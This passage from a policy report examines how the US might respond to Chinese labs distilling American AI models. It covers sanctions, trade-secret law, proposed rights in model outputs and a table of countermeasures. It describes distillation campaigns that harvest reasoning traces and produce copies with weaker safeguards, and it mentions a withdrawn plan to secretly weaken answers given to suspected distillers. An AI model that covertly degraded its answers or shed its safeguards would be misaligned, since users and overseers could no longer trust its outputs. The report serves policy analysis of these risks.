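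Listed companies can also evade the restrictions through new subsidiaries, which some have created within weeks of being listed. A rule that automatically covers majority-owned subsidiaries would prevent this, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

If China retaliates, Just Security expects it to limit exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, because American AI labs sell so little in China that restrictions on them would hardly matter. The United States has few reserves of heavy rare earths, which many industries need, and little capacity to separate them. A dispute over distillation could therefore harm manufacturers outside the AI industry. To limit this risk, Just Security advises the US government to base each measure on documented conduct and to state in advance what would lead it to reverse the measure.

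Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would stop much distillation and sees them more as punishment or a tool of foreign policy. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a given distillation campaign improved a model. Without that measurement, the government can't tell whether the benefit of sanctions is worth the risk of retaliation.

### Trade-secret statutes

Three U.S. trade-secret laws are already in force. The Economic Espionage Act allows criminal charges, the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows private lawsuits, and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 allows sanctions on foreigners who steal trade secrets. All three apply only to trade secrets, and a model's ordinary answers probably don't qualify. Just Security favors sanctions but advises against starting with these laws, partly for that reason and partly because the United States would struggle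 to enforce an indictment against someone in China.

Sokhansanj also objects that if the government declared distillation itself to be trade secret theft in order to punish Chinese labs, providers could cite that definition in lawsuits against American competitors. Congress would then have created a new kind of property without debating it. Stolen reasoning traces make a stronger trade secret case, as long as the government treats only the hidden traces as the secret, rather than everything the model writes.

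### The dispute over rights in outputs

The first argument for stronger protection is national security. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and raises the concern that capabilities taken from American models will reach the same buyers. The second is free-riding, the complaint in the title of Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). American labs fund their research with subscriptions and usage fees, which are harder to charge when a rival gives away a copy. The third is that distilled models have, in Anthropic's words, come out "without proportionally robust safeguards".

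The worry about military use is a reason to control who gets access, and the worry about safeguards is a reason to require safety testing. Only the free-riding argument supports a property right, and it is weakened by the fact that distillers pay for the outputs they use, even if the price doesn't cover the research behind them. Sokhansanj points out that AI developers have themselves built on open-source software, published research and other people's writing.

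The political scientist Benjamin Jensen proposed a middle course in testimony to Congress in May 2025, recommending "new statutory tools to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". This would not create a property right, but it has the same defect as H.R. 8283 because a company could change what counts as a crime by editing its terms.

The best reason for a new legal right over model outputs is that it would bind people who never dealt with the provider. A lab that buys transcripts from the provider's customers escapes nearly every existing legal claim, and account checks don't stop it either. The Homeland Security Committee's report finds that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If some of that data consists of model outputs, only a rule that applies to the outputs no matter who holds them would reach the buyer.

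But a right attached to the text itself would also bind everyone else who uses that text. A company that owns the code Claude wrote for it could need Anthropic's permission to train a model on that code. Universities that study distillation would need permission too. An American right would normally cover only copying in the United States, so it would restrict a startup in California much more effectively than a lab in Beijing. A provider might use it against a Chinese company that sells its model in America, but the government could restrict such sales without giving anyone a right in outputs.

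Sokhansanj would therefore target fraudulent access through information sharing, criminal prosecution under the CFAA and, where appropriate, sanctions. New output rights would favor the few companies that already have the most computing power and user data, because they could keep learning from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. Targeting fraudulent access leaves a gap for the transcript buyer. That gap is worth accepting until someone shows that much of the copying relies on bought transcripts, since a narrow ban on knowingly buying fraudulently obtained outputs would probably close most of it.

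Sokhansanj also wants CAISI, the government's testing body, to study the safety effects before Congress adopts stronger measures. The study would examine whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, whether existing open models already give the same help, and which kinds of access matter most. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also treats the size of the benefit to Chinese labs as the core question.

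One of Sokhansanj's reasons for doubt is that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's strongest models. This is weak evidence, because the count covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and OpenAI also accuses DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The later tests by Anthropic and OpenAI partly answer the question about access, since they show that a student model learns more from full reasoning than from summaries. But the tests compare one kind of distillation with another, so they don't show how much more dangerous a Chinese model is than it would have been without distillation.

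### Rarer copies and safer copies

Nearly every measure discussed here targets the distiller's access, chips or money, and none of these changes how a trained student model responds to a request for a bioweapon. The status column is current as of late November 2026, and the effects are inferences from the evidence above.

| Measure | Status | Effect on copying | Effect on a copy's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
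| account checks and bans | in use | costs more, but may move to other providers | none |
| protected reasoning | in use | less capable students | none, but less skill to misuse |
| secretly weakened answers | Anthropic withdrew its plan | less capable students | none |
| shared threat information | in use; safe harbor proposed | harder to switch providers | none |
| limits on overseas chips | in force since November 19 | slower training of any model | none |
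| H.R. 8283 | approved in committee | may deter labs that need American suppliers | none |
| sanctions for distillation | proposed | uncertain, given Z.AI's record | none, unless relief depends on safety |
| trade-secret statutes | in force | little for ordinary answers | none |
| new rights in outputs | under debate | mostly restricts copying in the US | none |

Fewer copies could still mean less harm. Hansen argues that slowing Chinese labs would give the United States more time to develop its own models safely. A less capable copy is also less useful to an attacker, even if it never refuses. But having fewer copies helps less when a developer publishes the weights, because if defenses cut unsafe copies from ten to one and that one is free to download, anyone who wants an unsafe model can still get it.

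Blocking access could make copies slightly less safe. A lab that can't access a cautious teacher model may turn to one that refuses less often, and its student model would be trained on fewer refusals. The effect is probably small for a lab that asks the teacher only about mathematics and programming.

To make a copy safer, someone has to persuade its developer to add safety training or its users to demand it. The government could adapt Just Security's sanctions plan for this. The plan already includes an exception that would let listed labs take part in discussions of AI safety. Its conditions for relief concern only distillation, but the government could also ask a lab to publish refusal tests for each model it releases. Large customers could require the same tests before they adopt a model, whether or not its developer had distilled another developer's model.
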